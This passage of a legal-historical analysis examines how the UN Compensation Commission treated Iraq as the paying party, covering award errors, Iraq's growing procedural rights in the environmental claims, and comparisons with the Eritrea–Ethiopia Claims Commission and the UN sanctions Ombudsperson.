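The total of $15.92 billion included $14.75 billion for lost production, which leaves about $1.17 billion for the burned oil. The panel therefore cut the claim for the burned oil by more than 80 per cent, or about $5.5 billion. The cut equals more than a tenth of everything the Commission awarded.

The panel made a very large cut to the claim after Iraq sent it a detailed technical reply, which the panel said had helped. Iraq does not deserve credit for the whole reduction, because the claim was more speculative than the one for lost production and the panel's experts might have found the same faults themselves. In most other corporate claims, Iraq never received the file, so it could not have written such a reply.

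### How long Iraq would have paid for an error

An error of $12 billion would be 23 per cent of all the money awarded, or almost three years of payments at 2018 export levels. The monthly figures in Iraq Oil Report's *Iraq Oil and Financial Dataset 2018* add up to about $83.3 billion in federal oil exports for that year. At 5 per cent, the rate the Security Council set in 2003, Iraq would have paid $4.2 billion.

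The Commission's actual payments lead to a similar answer. It had paid out $42.3 billion by July 2013 (UN News, *UN panel pays out over $1 billion in reparations for Iraq's invasion*) and $46.7 billion a year later (UN News, *UN panel pays out nearly $1.2 billion in reparations for Iraq’s invasion*). At that rate, $4.4 billion a year, paying $12 billion would take about two years and nine months.

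Iraq paid at lower rates after it resumed deposits in 2018. Arab News' *UN compensation panel pays out $270m for Kuwait oil company* gives a rate of 1.5 per cent. At that rate, with exports at their 2018 level, Iraq would have needed nearly ten years to pay $12 billion.

By July 2013 the Commission had paid every claim in full except the Kuwait Petroleum Corporation's claim for lost production. If the company's awards had been $12 billion smaller, the Commission would have owed claimants $40.4 billion in total, and Iraq would have finished paying before July 2013 instead of in January 2022.

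### Double payments and the auditors

On 28 June 2001 Iraq's representative, Riyadh al-Qaysi, complained to the Security Council about more ordinary mistakes. According to a United Nations summary of his speech, he said the Commission had awarded some claimants more than they asked for and had paid others twice. Gordon, citing the speech, reports that Iraq alleged 575 double payments.

The Commission was already correcting awards by the time of the speech. Its *Fourteenth Report of the Executive Secretary Pursuant to Article 41* (2001), dated six days earlier, recommended changes to awards in several categories, including A and C, where the panels had finished their work. The next report followed in September. But these reports could deal with any clerical or computational error, so they do not show that the Commission was looking for the double payments Iraq had in mind.

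Iraq was right that some claims contained errors, though its count was probably too low. The Commission's later search found errors in 30,000 claims, more than fifty times the number Iraq had alleged. The Commission might have found them sooner if Iraq's complaint had prompted it to search in 2001.

The sums were small, though. The $82.9 million involved was 0.16 per cent of all awards and averaged less than $2,800 per claim. Even if each of Iraq's 575 cases had involved $100,000, the maximum in category C, the total would have been $57.5 million. One doubtful assumption about Kuwait's oil could cost Iraq far more than all the duplicates the Commission found.

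The UN's internal auditors also examined the Commission and questioned some of its awards. The inquiry into the oil-for-food programme, led by Paul Volcker, a former head of the US central bank, published the auditors' reports in 2005. The Commission replied that auditors could not review legal decisions. That is reasonable for questions such as whether a loss was direct, because commissioners would not be independent if auditors could overrule them on the law.

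But the size of an award often depended on accounting and statistical questions that an auditor can answer, such as which years to average, which exchange rate to use and whether a claimant had counted a cost twice. If the answers also counted as legal decisions, nobody outside the Commission could correct them, because Iraq could not appeal.

### McGovern's argument about the total

McGovern doubts that Iraq's absence changed the total because the losses from the invasion "most probably did not exceed the losses awarded". Taken literally, this means that the awards were at least as large as the losses, so Iraq may have paid too much. He almost certainly meant that the awards did not exceed the losses.

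The corrected version is plausible, because some victims must have missed the deadline or lost the papers they needed, and the Commission paid no interest. But Iraq's absence could still have changed the total. Suppose the invasion caused $100 billion of losses and the Commission awarded $52.4 billion, including $5 billion on false or inflated claims. Iraq would have paid for only about half the damage it did, but $5 billion more than if it had been able to expose those claims. The extra $5 billion would not have helped the victims who received nothing.

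The way the Commission worked also counts against McGovern's conclusion. Iraq's debt was the sum of the individual awards, so a reduction in any of them would have reduced the total. Awards that were too high may have balanced awards that were too low, but Iraq would have argued only for lower ones. Its absence could have left the total unchanged if panels made larger cuts to claims because they knew nobody was defending Iraq. Some panels may have done so, but the cut to the burned-oil claim is not an example, because it came after Iraq had taken part.

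His conclusion was easier to defend when he published it in 2009. He put the payments up to then at about $20 billion, and it was far from certain that Iraq would ever pay the rest. Iraq's annual payments depended on its oil exports and the rate of the levy. If the payments had ended early, smaller awards might have changed only how claimants shared the money. But Iraq kept paying until it had covered every award, so it bore the full cost of any overpayment that the Commission did not recover.

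## What happened when Iraq was allowed to take part

In 1992 some members of the Governing Council argued that a larger role for Iraq would delay payments to victims. The Commission later gave Iraq such a role in some claims, first for oil and then for environmental damage, so the argument can be checked against what happened. The fullest account comes from de Silva, who worked on the environmental claims as a legal officer from September 2002 to May 2005. He knew of internal disputes that the Commission never made public, but he is partly judging his own work, since he belonged to the team that wanted Iraq to have more rights.

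De Silva divides Iraq's treatment into three periods. From 1991 to 1997, Iraq could participate very little. Its position improved between 1998 and 2003, as the major powers disagreed over Iraq and the Governing Council revised the rules. From 2003 to 2005, after the American-led invasion, it had more say in the environmental claims than it had in any other claims.

### The burning wells

One of the largest exceptions in the first period was the Kuwait Oil Company's claim for the cost of bringing its damaged wells under control. By the company's count, Iraqi forces had blown up 798 of its 914 working wells, leaving 603 on fire and 45 gushing oil without burning. About 27 firefighting teams from around the world worked on the wells, and the last fire went out in November 1991.

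The company asked for $951.6 million. According to the UN Compensation Commission's *Executive Summary of the Report and Recommendations Made by the Panel* (1996), the panel classified the claim as unusually large or complex and asked Iraq to respond to the statement of claim and the documents filed with it. Iraq blamed allied bombing for the fires, questioned the company's witnesses and raised financial and technical objections. It also attended part of the hearing under protest.

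The panel recommended $610 million, or 64 per cent of the claim. It moved almost all of the rest, about $338 million, to other Kuwaiti claims. Most of that was for equipment that the company had gone on using to rebuild its oilfields, so another panel would have to decide how much of the cost Iraq owed. The panel rejected only $3.1 million outright, mainly wages that the company would have paid its own firefighters anyway, and the company dropped another $0.9 million after the hearing. Even if Iraq's defence led to both reductions, it saved Iraq only about $4 million in this claim.

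The case is better evidence about delay. The company filed its claim in July 1993, and the Governing Council decided it on 17 December 1996 (UN Compensation Commission, *Decision concerning the Well Blowout Control Claim*, 1996). Almost twenty months passed before the claim had a panel. Once the panel had asked Iraq for its response, the case took less than thirteen more months, close to the twelve that the rules normally allowed. The panel kept to this pace partly by refusing Iraq's request for a postponement. The case therefore shows that a panel could hear a respondent quickly, but not that Iraq had enough time.

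### The dispute of 2000

The United States, the United Kingdom and France worked closely together when the Commission was set up. This changed in 1998, when France and Russia opposed Operation Desert Fox, an American and British military operation against Iraq. France and Russia also wanted to resume trade with Iraq, and governments were increasingly concerned about the humanitarian crisis there.

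In 2000, a $15.9 billion award to the Kuwait Petroleum Corporation came before the Governing Council. Because the Council worked by consensus, France or Russia could hold up the award unless other members forced a vote. According to newspaper reports cited by de Silva, the two countries had blocked it twice by early July. Iraq had apparently threatened to cancel contracts if the award went through, and the United States threatened to call the Council's first vote. Sergei Lavrov, then Russia's ambassador to the UN, asked the Security Council to cut the levy on Iraq's oil from 30 to 20 per cent, and reportedly also wanted an investigation of the Commission.

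Kuwait's oil company got its award later that year. The Security Council reduced the levy to 25 per cent, halfway between the old rate and Russia's proposal, and agreed to a review of the Commission's procedures. The timing strongly suggests a bargain. De Silva thinks the United States and the United Kingdom accepted a larger role for Iraq in return for keeping most of the sanctions, though he admits he has no evidence for this.

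The environmental claims were another reason, besides the oil award, to review the rules. The panel for those claims was due to start its first review in March 2000, and a committee of the Governing Council wanted to deal with the question of Iraq's participation before then. The UN Compensation Commission (2000) reported that the Council had discussed the question again before its June session. Iraq had been asking for a change since 1996.

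The result was Decision 114, which the Governing Council adopted on 7 December 2000 under the title UN Compensation Commission's *Decision concerning the review of current UNCC procedures* (2000). It left panels free to decide how far to involve Iraq, but gave them much clearer guidance. On de Silva's reading of the decision:

- Iraq should receive the claim file if it was a party to the contract in dispute, if the loss had occurred in Iraq, if the claim was for more than $100 million, or if the panel thought that sending the file would help it check the claim.
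- The file should reach Iraq before the panel began its proceedings on the claim.
- Iraq should have an extra six months to answer a claim for more than $1 billion.
- Panels should hold hearings on claims of $1 billion or more, and the decision encouraged them to do so for environmental claims and others that raised difficult issues.

These terms restored much of what the secretariat's March 1992 draft would have given Iraq, but they came too late for many claims. The individual claims in categories A, B and C and the Kuwait Petroleum Corporation's two claims account for more than two-fifths of all the money the Commission awarded, and the Governing Council had already decided nearly all of them.

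### Paying for lawyers and scientists

Decision 114 gave Iraq more material to review but no money to hire experts to review it. The Governing Council could not agree on funding in December 2000 and postponed the question. Six months later it approved the money, for the environmental claims only, in the UN Compensation Commission's *Decision concerning the arrangement to provide technical assistance to Iraq* (2001). Iraq could spend up to $5 million on lawyers and scientists, under the Commission's supervision. Payne, who was also a lawyer on the environmental claims, confirms that the money came from the compensation fund, so Iraq was paying for its defence out of its own oil revenue. The limit was a little over 1 per cent of the Commission's running costs.

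The Council justified the exception by saying that environmental claims were complex and there was little international practice to follow. De Silva finds this unconvincing, because some oil claims were at least as complex and Iraq got no such help with those. He gives more weight to pressure from the environmental panel and its staff.

The panel had three members: Thomas Mensah of Ghana, the first president of the International Tribunal for the Law of the Sea; José Allen, an American lawyer; and Peter Sand, a German legal scholar who had written about the public's right to environmental information. In January 2000, before the rules changed, they asked the secretariat to find a quick way of sending Iraq the claim files. They also held a hearing on the first group of claims before Decision 114 encouraged such hearings.

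The funding came too late for the early claims. The Governing Council approved the first instalment of environmental awards two days after approving the funding. Iraq's lawyers and experts were in place by the summer of 2002, and the UN Compensation Commission issued the panel's report on the second instalment on 3 October that year. Their work mattered mostly for the third, fourth and fifth instalments. De Silva thought Iraq's written and oral arguments became much better once these advisers had started.

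### How the panel opened its files

Most of the $84 billion in environmental claims came from six countries in the region: Iran, Jordan, Kuwait, Saudi Arabia, Syria and Turkey. The panel first awarded them money for scientific studies, so they could measure the damage before asking for compensation. The results came in over several years, and Iraq needed to see them to answer the later claims.

At first the secretariat had to write to a claimant every time it wanted to send Iraq new material, then wait while the claimant removed confidential information. This delay came from the Commission's own precautions, not from anything Iraq did. After March 2003 the secretariat told all the claimants at once that anything they submitted might go to Iraq, and that they should remove anything confidential beforehand. This gave Iraq more information and saved the Commission time.

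Claimants' answers to the panel's questions were still confidential, but in January 2003 the panel let the secretariat send Iraq the information in them, provided it was not in question-and-answer form. A lawyer therefore had to rewrite the answers as a new document. The panel also released fifty research studies that Kuwait had supplied in reply to its questions. After the 2003 invasion, Iraq received the answers themselves.

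The panel allowed Iraq's experts to meet its scientific consultants, from the Boston firm Industrial Economics, only after it had allowed every other form of participation. Under guidelines from June 2000, the consultants could discuss claims with the claimants, suggest changes to proposed studies and point out useful scientific methods. Iraq asked for similar meetings during the third instalment, largely without success. The panel issued guidelines for Iraq's meetings in November 2003, more than three years after those for the claimants. Iraq's experts could then ask the consultants to explain material in the fourth and fifth instalments.

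The hearing on the third instalment took place during the invasion of Iraq. De Silva was present when Schneider, Iraq's lawyer, remarked that his client was under attack as he spoke.

### What Iraq was still refused

Iraq's experts never inspected the damaged sites. During the third instalment, Iraq asked to send them to Kuwait and Saudi Arabia, and both countries refused. Kuwait understandably would not have wanted Iraqi officials in its oilfields, but Iraq could use its defence money to hire independent foreign scientists. Keeping them out is harder to justify, since the panel's consultants were visiting sites in the claimant countries.

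Iraq also could not put its own questions to claimants. The panel's consultants wrote a report on each claim, covering the likely cause of the damage and the cost of repairing it, but neither Iraq nor the claimants could see these reports. None of the three commissioners was a scientist, and they usually based their decisions on the reports. Iraq could therefore challenge mistakes in a claimant's evidence but not in the consultants' analysis.

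An Iranian claim in the fifth instalment shows how much could still happen without Iraq seeing it. Iran said smoke from Kuwait's burning wells had reduced its harvests, and its crop statistics showed a fall in production. The consultants thought at first that the smoke might have been the cause, but that others, such as rainfall or poor soil, were just as likely. The lawyer handling the claim recommended rejecting it. At the panel's meeting, one of the consultants' experts was more favourable to Iran, but the commissioners still leaned towards rejection.

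The Commission's managers then asked to speak to the commissioners alone. When the meeting resumed, the panel had changed its mind. It made an award based on the statistics, with a discount for other possible causes, although it had consistently refused to rely on statistics alone in other environmental claims. De Silva's account rests on his own notes and a colleague's recollection, and neither of them knew what the managers had said. The managers may simply have reminded the panel that other panels accepted such evidence. That would have been a reasonable argument, but Iraq's lawyers might have had a good answer and had no chance to give it.

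### The results of the environmental claims

The Commission awarded $5.2 billion for environmental damage, about 6 per cent of the amount claimed. The table combines de Silva's award rates with his account of what Iraq was allowed to do in each instalment. Part of that account comes from a later chapter in which he tabulates Iraq's rights.

| Instalment | Main purpose of the claims | Funded defence | Claimants' answers to the panel | Meetings with the panel's experts | Share awarded |
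|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| First | Studies of the damage | No | No | No | 24% |
| Second | Money already spent | Limited | No | No | 81% |
| Third | Cleaning and restoration | Yes | In rewritten form | Very limited | 11.5% |
| Fourth | Cleaning and restoration | Yes | Yes | Yes | 12.6% |
| Fifth | Compensation for other losses | Yes | Yes | Yes | 0.5% |

The award rate was much lower once Iraq had a proper defence, but the claims had also become harder to prove, so Iraq's arguments may not have caused the drop. A government in the second instalment mainly had to show that it had spent the money. Later claimants had to prove that the damage existed, that the war had caused it and that their proposed remedy was reasonable, often without good records of the environment's condition before 1990.

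Two comparisons within the table also count against the simple explanation. The panel cut the first instalment by three-quarters, partly because the consultants redesigned and shortened the proposed studies, although Iraq had hardly any part in it. The third and fourth instalments are the most alike, since both were mainly about restoration. Iraq had more rights in the fourth, yet the award rate was slightly higher than in the third.

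The fifth instalment had a very low rate and must have contained at least roughly half of all the money sought, because otherwise it could not have pulled the overall rate down to 6 per cent. The panel reviewed it alongside the fourth, so claimants had too little time to revise their figures in light of the earlier awards. Some of them may have received too little because of the Commission's timetable, regardless of what Iraq argued.

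### Arguments that the panel accepted

The best evidence of Iraq's influence comes from individual claims. In the third instalment, Kuwait and Saudi Arabia wanted to dig up oil-contaminated sand, burn off the oil at high temperature and put the sand back. Iraq objected that the method was expensive and would itself harm the environment. The heat would have killed everything living in the sand. The panel chose a much cheaper approach, using ploughing and similar measures to help the land recover naturally.

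Kuwait and Saudi Arabia tried to reopen the decision under the rule for correcting errors. They failed because the rule did not cover disagreements about the merits. The lack of an appeal, which usually worked against Iraq, protected it here. Both countries dropped the method from their later claims.

However, the panel's consultants already preferred natural recovery and had written questions to the claimants with it in mind. Iraq's argument supported their view and may have made the panel more confident, but the panel might well have reached the same decision without it. De Silva says the same of most of the Iraqi arguments the panel accepted in these instalments.

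The saving also disadvantaged the claimants, because natural recovery takes longer and so means more years without healthy land and wildlife. In principle, this should have increased what Kuwait and Saudi Arabia could claim for those years in the fifth instalment, but they did not have time to adjust their claims. A successful defence can make an award more accurate in one respect but less accurate in another if the claimant has no chance to respond.

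Iraq also objected when claimants tried to increase the amounts of claims they had already filed, and the panel upheld some of these objections. The successful objections are a clearer sign of Iraq's influence than the dispute about sand, because they were legal points that the scientific consultants were unlikely to raise, though the panel's own lawyers might have noticed them.

De Silva concludes that Iraq's participation made the awards more accurate, and that it neither delayed the environmental claims unreasonably nor led to the obstruction some governments had feared. The second conclusion has better support. The panel began its formal review in 2000 and finished in 2005, the year the Commission completed all its claims. In that time it considered Iraq's written answers, held hearings and arranged meetings between experts. But these claims were few and governments had prepared them,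 so they do not show how Iraq's participation would have affected the small individual claims.

### Why Iraq gained these rights

De Silva's main explanation is political. In his view, the United States and the United Kingdom kept Iraq's role small at first because they wanted to punish it and compensate their allies. They had to compromise after France broke with them in 1998. After 2003, they were responsible for rebuilding Iraq and no longer had any reason to make its defence harder.

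The strongest evidence for this is that the Commission's managers reprimanded staff for sending claimants' answers to Iraq during the first two instalments, but did not object when the panel decided to send such answers after the invasion. The panel was the same and the answers were just as confidential, so Iraq's new standing with Washington is the most obvious reason for the change.

Politics explains less about the years before 1998. The panel in the burning-wells case invited Iraq to respond in 1995, when the American, British and French governments were still united against it. The size of the claim explains that invitation better. Even in 1992, members of the Governing Council who wanted a small role for Iraq were more willing to hear it on large government and corporate claims than on individual ones. Decision 114 followed the same distinction with its thresholds of $100 million and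 $1 billion. By December 2000 the Commission had also dealt with most of the individual claims, so the argument that hearing Iraq would keep poor families waiting was much weaker.

Politics and the size of the claims don't fully explain why Iraq did so much better in the environmental claims than in other large claims of the same years. Another panel, reviewing the Kuwaiti government's other claims under the same rules, sent Iraq the files but refused requests for a hearing in three of its five instalments. This contrast supports de Silva's view that the environmental panel and its staff made a real difference, as does the decision to release the content of claimants' answers in January 2003, two months before the invasion.

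De Silva's account calls for some caution because he is crediting his own colleagues and acknowledges that much of his evidence is circumstantial. The Governing Council might always have intended to give Iraq more rights in the environmental claims, or the managers might have done more than he noticed. Still, a mixed explanation fits the facts better than a purely political one, because the panel pressed for Iraq's participation from the start and politics mostly affected how much the managers and the Governing Council would allow.

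The timing of Iraq's rights is troubling because Iraq had the least protection when it most needed a fair procedure, while the states that controlled the Commission were most hostile to it. Its rights expanded most after those same states had replaced its government.

### De Silva's proposals

De Silva wants any future body for war claims to set out the respondent's rights in advance. The respondent should see all the evidence, be able to question claimants and normally have access to the damaged sites. Neither side should communicate with the decision-makers without the other knowing. Both should be able to read and challenge the advice of the body's experts, and related awards should be far enough apart for claimants to revise their claims. He also recommends collecting environmental data before and soon after a conflict, because the Commission's studies began about a decade after the damage,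 when some of the evidence had disappeared.

The case for sharing expert advice is especially strong. By the end, Iraq had lawyers, scientists and most of the claimants' evidence, but it still could not see the reports the panel relied on most. The consultants themselves later called for more openness. Disclosure would also have added little work or delay, because the reports already existed and the Commission could have set a short deadline for comments.

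De Silva goes further, suggesting that hearings should be open to the public and the press and that the governing body should publish its proceedings. This might have helped outsiders trust the Commission, but the Commission never tried it, so its record offers little evidence on whether openness would have improved the awards. Public hearings could also be difficult for claimants with commercial or personal secrets, although a compensation body could hear that evidence in private.

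De Silva also thinks that fairer treatment helped Iraq make peace with its neighbours. Iraq and the claimant countries later agreed on a system for checking that environmental awards were spent on the promised restoration work, and he believes that Iraq's part in the claims made this cooperation easier. That is plausible, but by then Iraq had a new government, and Kuwait would have had good reason to cooperate with it even without the hearings.

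## How later programmes treated the party that pays

The Eritrea–Ethiopia Claims Commission was already giving respondents most of the rights that de Silva recommends while the UN Compensation Commission was still deciding its last claims against Iraq. Eritrea and Ethiopia had fought a border war from May 1998 to June 2000, and in their peace agreement that December they created the Claims Commission to decide what each owed the other.

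The Security Council set up a review for people on one of its sanctions lists, and BP reached a settlement after its 2010 oil spill. Both arrangements protected the party that bore the cost, but in different ways. People on a sanctions list do not pay compensation, but they lose control of their money through a decision of the same fifteen governments that approved the awards against Iraq.

### Eritrea and Ethiopia as equal parties

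Iraq had no part in choosing the UN Compensation Commission's commissioners. Eritrea and Ethiopia, by contrast, each appointed two of the five arbitrators on their claims commission, and those four chose the fifth (Matheson 2009, *Eritrea-Ethiopia Claims Commission*). Either state could challenge an arbitrator whose impartiality it had good reason to doubt. If the other state and the arbitrator both opposed the challenge, an authority designated by the UN Secretary-General decided it.

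Hans van Houtte was president of the Eritrea-Ethiopia Claims Commission and John Crook was a member, according to the press release issued with its last awards (Eritrea-Ethiopia Claims Commission, 2009). Van Houtte had served at the UN Compensation Commission, and Crook had defended it in print. At the Eritrea-Ethiopia commission, they applied a procedure in which the respondent could answer every claim. This is consistent with what they had written, since van Houtte had argued that a hearing for every claimant would take too long, and here there were only two claimant governments.

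The Eritrea-Ethiopia Claims Commission's *Rules of Procedure* required the arbitrators to treat both states equally and give each a full chance to present its case. A claimant had to set out the facts, the violation of international law and the remedy it wanted. The respondent filed a defence with its own evidence, and each side received what the other submitted. If the arbitrators appointed an expert, both states received the report and could comment on it. Both could also attend any site inspection. Iraq asked for much the same rights in the UN Compensation Commission's environmental claims but did not get them.

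Hearings were private unless both states agreed otherwise. The arbitrators had to publish their awards, but could remove personal details and military secrets. They also had to give reasons unless the states agreed to do without them. Neither state could appeal. Within sixty days of an award, a state could ask only for an interpretation, the correction of a clerical or arithmetical error, or a ruling on a claim that the arbitrators had overlooked. The two states were hardly better able than Iraq to challenge an award, although they had helped to choose the arbitrators.

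No known document shows that criticism of the UN Compensation Commission led to these rules. The rules do not mention the Commission and name as their model the Permanent Court of Arbitration's optional rules for disputes between two states. *Understanding "IMCCs"* (Brilmayer, 2018), an article by a Yale law professor who was Eritrea's lead counsel, offers a simpler explanation. She points out that when two states can both bring claims, each expects to be a claimant in some cases and a respondent in others, so a rule that makes claims harder to prove hurts it in the first role and helps it in the second. Neither Eritrea nor Ethiopia would have agreed to a procedure that shut out the respondent, because each was going to be one. Kuwait and the other governments with claims against Iraq did not have to worry about becoming respondents themselves.

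### Liability first, then the amount

The arbitrators decided liability first and then damages. According to the Permanent Court of Arbitration, which served as the registry, they heard the liability claims between December 2002 and April 2005 and issued fifteen awards on them. They found that Eritrea had started the war unlawfully and that both states had mistreated prisoners and civilians. They then held two rounds of hearings on damages, in April 2007 and May 2008.

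A state found liable could not reopen that finding, but it could still dispute how many people it had harmed and what the harm was worth, as in the claims over wrongful expulsion. Iraq's defenders wanted Iraq to have the same opportunity.

Eritrea sought compensation for 43,319 people with both nationalities whom, it said, Ethiopia had wrongly expelled. It appeared to want $10,000 for each, or about $433 million. Ethiopia replied with a calculation of its own, which the Eritrea-Ethiopia Claims Commission's *Final Award* on Eritrea's claims sets out:

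1. It began with the 66,022 people who had taken part, in Ethiopia, in the 1993 referendum on Eritrean independence, and who might therefore have acquired a second nationality.
2. It subtracted 15,475 people whom it had expelled lawfully and 36,027 who belonged to a separate group holding yellow cards.
3. That left about 14,500. Ethiopia estimated that half of them had gone voluntarily, so it could have wrongly expelled no more than 7,260.

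Eritrea answered that Ethiopia had left out about 70,000 children who had acquired Eritrean nationality from their parents. The arbitrators accepted neither method. They settled on roughly 15,000 people and awarded $15 million, or about $1,000 each. Their figure was about twice Ethiopia's and a third of Eritrea's. Nobody can know what they would have decided on Eritrea's evidence alone, but a panel that receives only one estimate will find it much harder to notice that the starting point is doubtful.

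Eritrea's defence was just as useful against one of Ethiopia's largest claims, which sought more than $2 billion for investment that Ethiopia said the war had driven away. Eritrea argued that investment had risen before the war only because of a brief privatisation programme, and that investors had many reasons for their decisions. When the arbitrators asked how lost private investment became a loss to the state, Ethiopia's lawyers confirmed that the state had lost no property or funds directly. The arbitrators dismissed the claim.

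The respondent seems to have contributed less to other reductions. Ethiopia claimed $67.4 million for supplies that a relief society had given to displaced people. The arbitrators noticed that food made up almost 90 per cent of the claim, that the prices were round numbers, and that donors had apparently donated the food. They awarded $1.5 million. This supports the argument of the UN Compensation Commission's defenders that careful decision-makers can find the weaknesses in a claim by themselves.

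Ethiopia sought a total of about $14.3 billion and Eritrea nearly $6 billion. The Eritrea-Ethiopia Claims Commission's *Final Award* (2009) on Ethiopia's claims granted Ethiopia $174.0 million. The commission awarded Eritrea $161.5 million, plus $2.1 million for individuals on whose behalf Eritrea had claimed. Ethiopia won about 1 per cent of what it had sought and Eritrea about 3 per cent, compared with 15 per cent at the UN Compensation Commission.

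A respondent's presence explains only part of that difference. Iraq was liable for every direct loss from its invasion, whereas the arbitrators in The Hague compensated only for particular violations that a state had proved. They also refused to make Eritrea pay for everything that followed from its decision to start the war. They acknowledged that their awards probably fell short of the real damage, because two poor states could not gather all the evidence. Even with a full hearing for both sides, they were prepared to set amounts by "estimation, or even guesswork", as long as the result lay within the range that the evidence suggested.

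The arbitrators also considered whether the payer could afford to pay. Ethiopia's claims came to more than three times Eritrea's estimated national product for 2005, measured by purchasing power. Ethiopia argued that the effect on ordinary Eritreans was irrelevant because the government would owe the money. The arbitrators disagreed, since a very large award would take money from health care and education. They considered whether the law required a cap, to ensure that a state could still meet its people's basic needs, but concluded that they did not have to decide. Iraq never had such a cap on its total debt.

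These rights made the proceedings longer. Under the peace agreement, the arbitrators had to try to finish within three years of the filing deadline, by December 2004, but they finished in August 2009. The two governments caused some of the delay, as both asked for an extension in 2003. After the liability awards, the arbitrators warned that a precise assessment of damages would take years more, and they ordered a "fast-track" procedure with few filings and fixed dates. Although both states met every deadline, more than three years passed between that order and the final awards.

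### The mass-claims procedure that neither state used

The arbitrators had also designed a procedure for individual victims, which bears directly on how to give a respondent a say in very many small claims, a problem the UN Compensation Commission never solved. The Eritrea-Ethiopia Claims Commission's *Decision Number 2* created six categories of claim, five for individuals (expulsion, displacement, treatment of prisoners of war, detention of civilians and other losses) and one for governments. Individuals could claim a fixed sum at one of two levels, depending on their evidence. The Eritrea-Ethiopia Claims Commission later set a multiplier of three for households claiming for expulsion or displacement.

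Each government would have grouped its citizens' claims by the violation behind them. Both states would then have argued over whether the violation had happened and who was responsible. If the claimant's side won, the arbitrators would have tested a random sample of the files and cut the compensation for the whole group by the share of sampled claims that lacked adequate evidence. If 10,000 people each claimed $500 and a fifth of the sampled claims lacked such evidence, the total would fall from $5 million to $4 million.

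The respondent could have contested the main question once, for everyone, and bad claims would not have increased the amount it paid. Honest claimants would have borne the cost of those claims instead, because the cut applied to them too. That is harsh on someone with good evidence, but it would have spared the payer Iraq's problem with false claims.

The procedure's design is promising but untested, because neither government used it. The arbitrators blamed limited time and resources, and the timetable supports that explanation. Brilmayer dates the rules to 1 October 2001, and the deadline for all claims was 12 December. Two of the world's poorest countries therefore had ten weeks to collect forms from people whom the war had scattered. Both chose to claim as states, using what had happened to their citizens as evidence. Only Eritrea filed for named individuals, six in total.

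### Awards that nobody paid

The arbitrators ended both final awards by saying they were confident that the governments would pay promptly and use the money to help civilians. Matheson reports that Eritrea accepted the outcome "without any equivocation", while Ethiopia complained that it had received very little for an act of aggression. He also notes that there was no fund to pay the awards, so payment depended on two governments with little money.

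Neither Ethiopia nor Eritrea paid the damages it owed the other. The amounts nearly cancelled out, with Ethiopia ahead by about $10.5 million, and Brilmayer says the governments treated this as a reason to transfer nothing. Picard and Yihdego, in *Ethiopia and Eritrea*, confirm that the damages were still unpaid after the two countries made peace in 2018. Picard had been Ethiopia's counsel and Brilmayer Eritrea's, so they had no common interest in giving the same account.

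Brilmayer thinks victims ended up worse off than if the body had never existed. The peace agreement made it the only place where they could bring such claims, so when it closed they were left without compensation and could not bring their claims anywhere else.

She explains this by asking whose interests a claims commission serves. She identifies four aims: compensation, retribution, deterrence and closure, meaning a final end to the dispute. Victims want compensation, and an award is worth nothing to them until someone pays it. Other governments mostly want closure, because a war next door sends refugees across their borders or disrupts their trade. A claims commission gives them closure even if it rejects good claims or the loser never pays. Supporting one is also a convenient way to stay neutral, since a government can call for arbitration without saying who is right.

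Brilmayer thinks the founding texts show which aim came first. The agreement behind the Iran–United States Claims Tribunal set up a security account for awards, and the Security Council gave the UN Compensation Commission a share of Iraq's oil revenue. The agreement between Eritrea and Ethiopia has two sentences on payment, in which the parties promise to pay. The commission it created had no full-time staff or offices of its own. Brilmayer infers that the two governments and their foreign sponsors, including the United States, must have known that victims were unlikely to receive anything.

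Poverty is an alternative explanation. Brilmayer replies that everyone knew how poor the two states were in 2000, so their poverty only makes it stranger that they set up the process. Her reply is persuasive about the foreign sponsors but less so about Ethiopia, which, according to Picard and Yihdego, stressed its right to reparations from the earliest peace talks. A government can badly want compensation and still sign a weak promise of it because it wants the war to end. Brilmayer also treats bringing the claims as states as the only practical choice, although her own client made that choice along with Ethiopia, and the arbitrators had offered another route.

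Her distinction also helps to explain the position of a respondent. A payer wants closure too, so that it will not face the same claims again. Eritrea and Ethiopia got closure and a full hearing. Iraq got no full hearing, and claimants could still sue it in national courts. But Iraq's victims received their money, while victims in the Horn of Africa received none from the awards. Those awards went unpaid because there was no fund, not because the arbitrators' procedure was fair to the payer. Nothing in that procedure would have prevented the two states from setting up a fund if they had been able to afford one.

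### Kadi and the review of sanctions lists

The Security Council changed how it treated one group of sanctions targets while the UN Compensation Commission was still paying claims. From 1999 it required all states to freeze the assets of listed people and organisations, and the list came to cover those linked to the Taliban and al-Qaida. A committee of all fifteen Council members decided by consensus who was on it, acting on proposals from governments, whose evidence was often secret.

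In October 2001 the committee listed Yassin Abdullah Kadi, a Saudi businessman, and the European Union froze his assets in Europe. Nobody told him what the evidence was. At first, listed people could only ask a government to take up their case. From 2006 they could write to a UN office called the Focal Point, but it only passed their requests on to governments.

Kadi sued the EU institutions that had implemented the freeze. A lower EU court ruled against him in 2005, holding that it had almost no power to review a measure that the Security Council had made compulsory. On 3 September 2008 the European Court of Justice disagreed. It said it could not judge the Council's resolution but had to review the EU regulation implementing it. It annulled the regulation as far as it concerned Kadi, because he had been unable to learn or answer the evidence against him. The judges left the freeze in force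 for three months so that the EU could correct the fault.

The EU sent Kadi a short summary of reasons, considered his reply and froze his assets again. He sued again and won in 2010. In July 2013 the Court of Justice upheld that judgment. It held that at least one of the stated reasons for a freeze must have enough evidence behind it, and that EU judges must be able to check that evidence.

These judgments did not remove anyone from the UN's list. What they threatened was its enforcement in Europe, because EU states would have had to choose between obeying the Council and obeying their own court. On 17 December 2009, fifteen months after Kadi's first victory, the Council created the Office of the Ombudsperson in resolution 1904. An application now works like this:

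1. The listed person or organisation applies directly to the Ombudsperson, who has four months to collect information from governments and can extend this by two.
2. The Ombudsperson spends a further two months, again with a possible extension of two, putting the case to the applicant and hearing the reply, often in person.
3. The Ombudsperson reports to the committee and recommends whether the name should stay. The test is whether there is now a reasonable and credible basis for the listing.
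4. If the recommendation is to remove the name, it comes off after sixty days, unless all fifteen members agree to keep it or one of them refers the matter to the Security Council.

The fourth step, which the original scheme lacked, made the greatest difference. In 2009 the Ombudsperson could only set out the arguments, and one government could still block a removal. Since June 2011, a government that wants to keep a name on the list against the Ombudsperson's advice has had to persuade every other committee member or take the issue to the Council. Kadi used the procedure, and the committee removed him in October 2012, eleven years after listing him.

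By the early 2020s the office had received around a hundred applications, and about seven in ten of the completed cases had ended in removal. The committee had not overturned any recommendation to remove a name. The success rate suggests that the list contained many people who no longer belonged on it, or perhaps never had. It is not a measure of the whole list's accuracy, because people with a strong case are more likely to apply.

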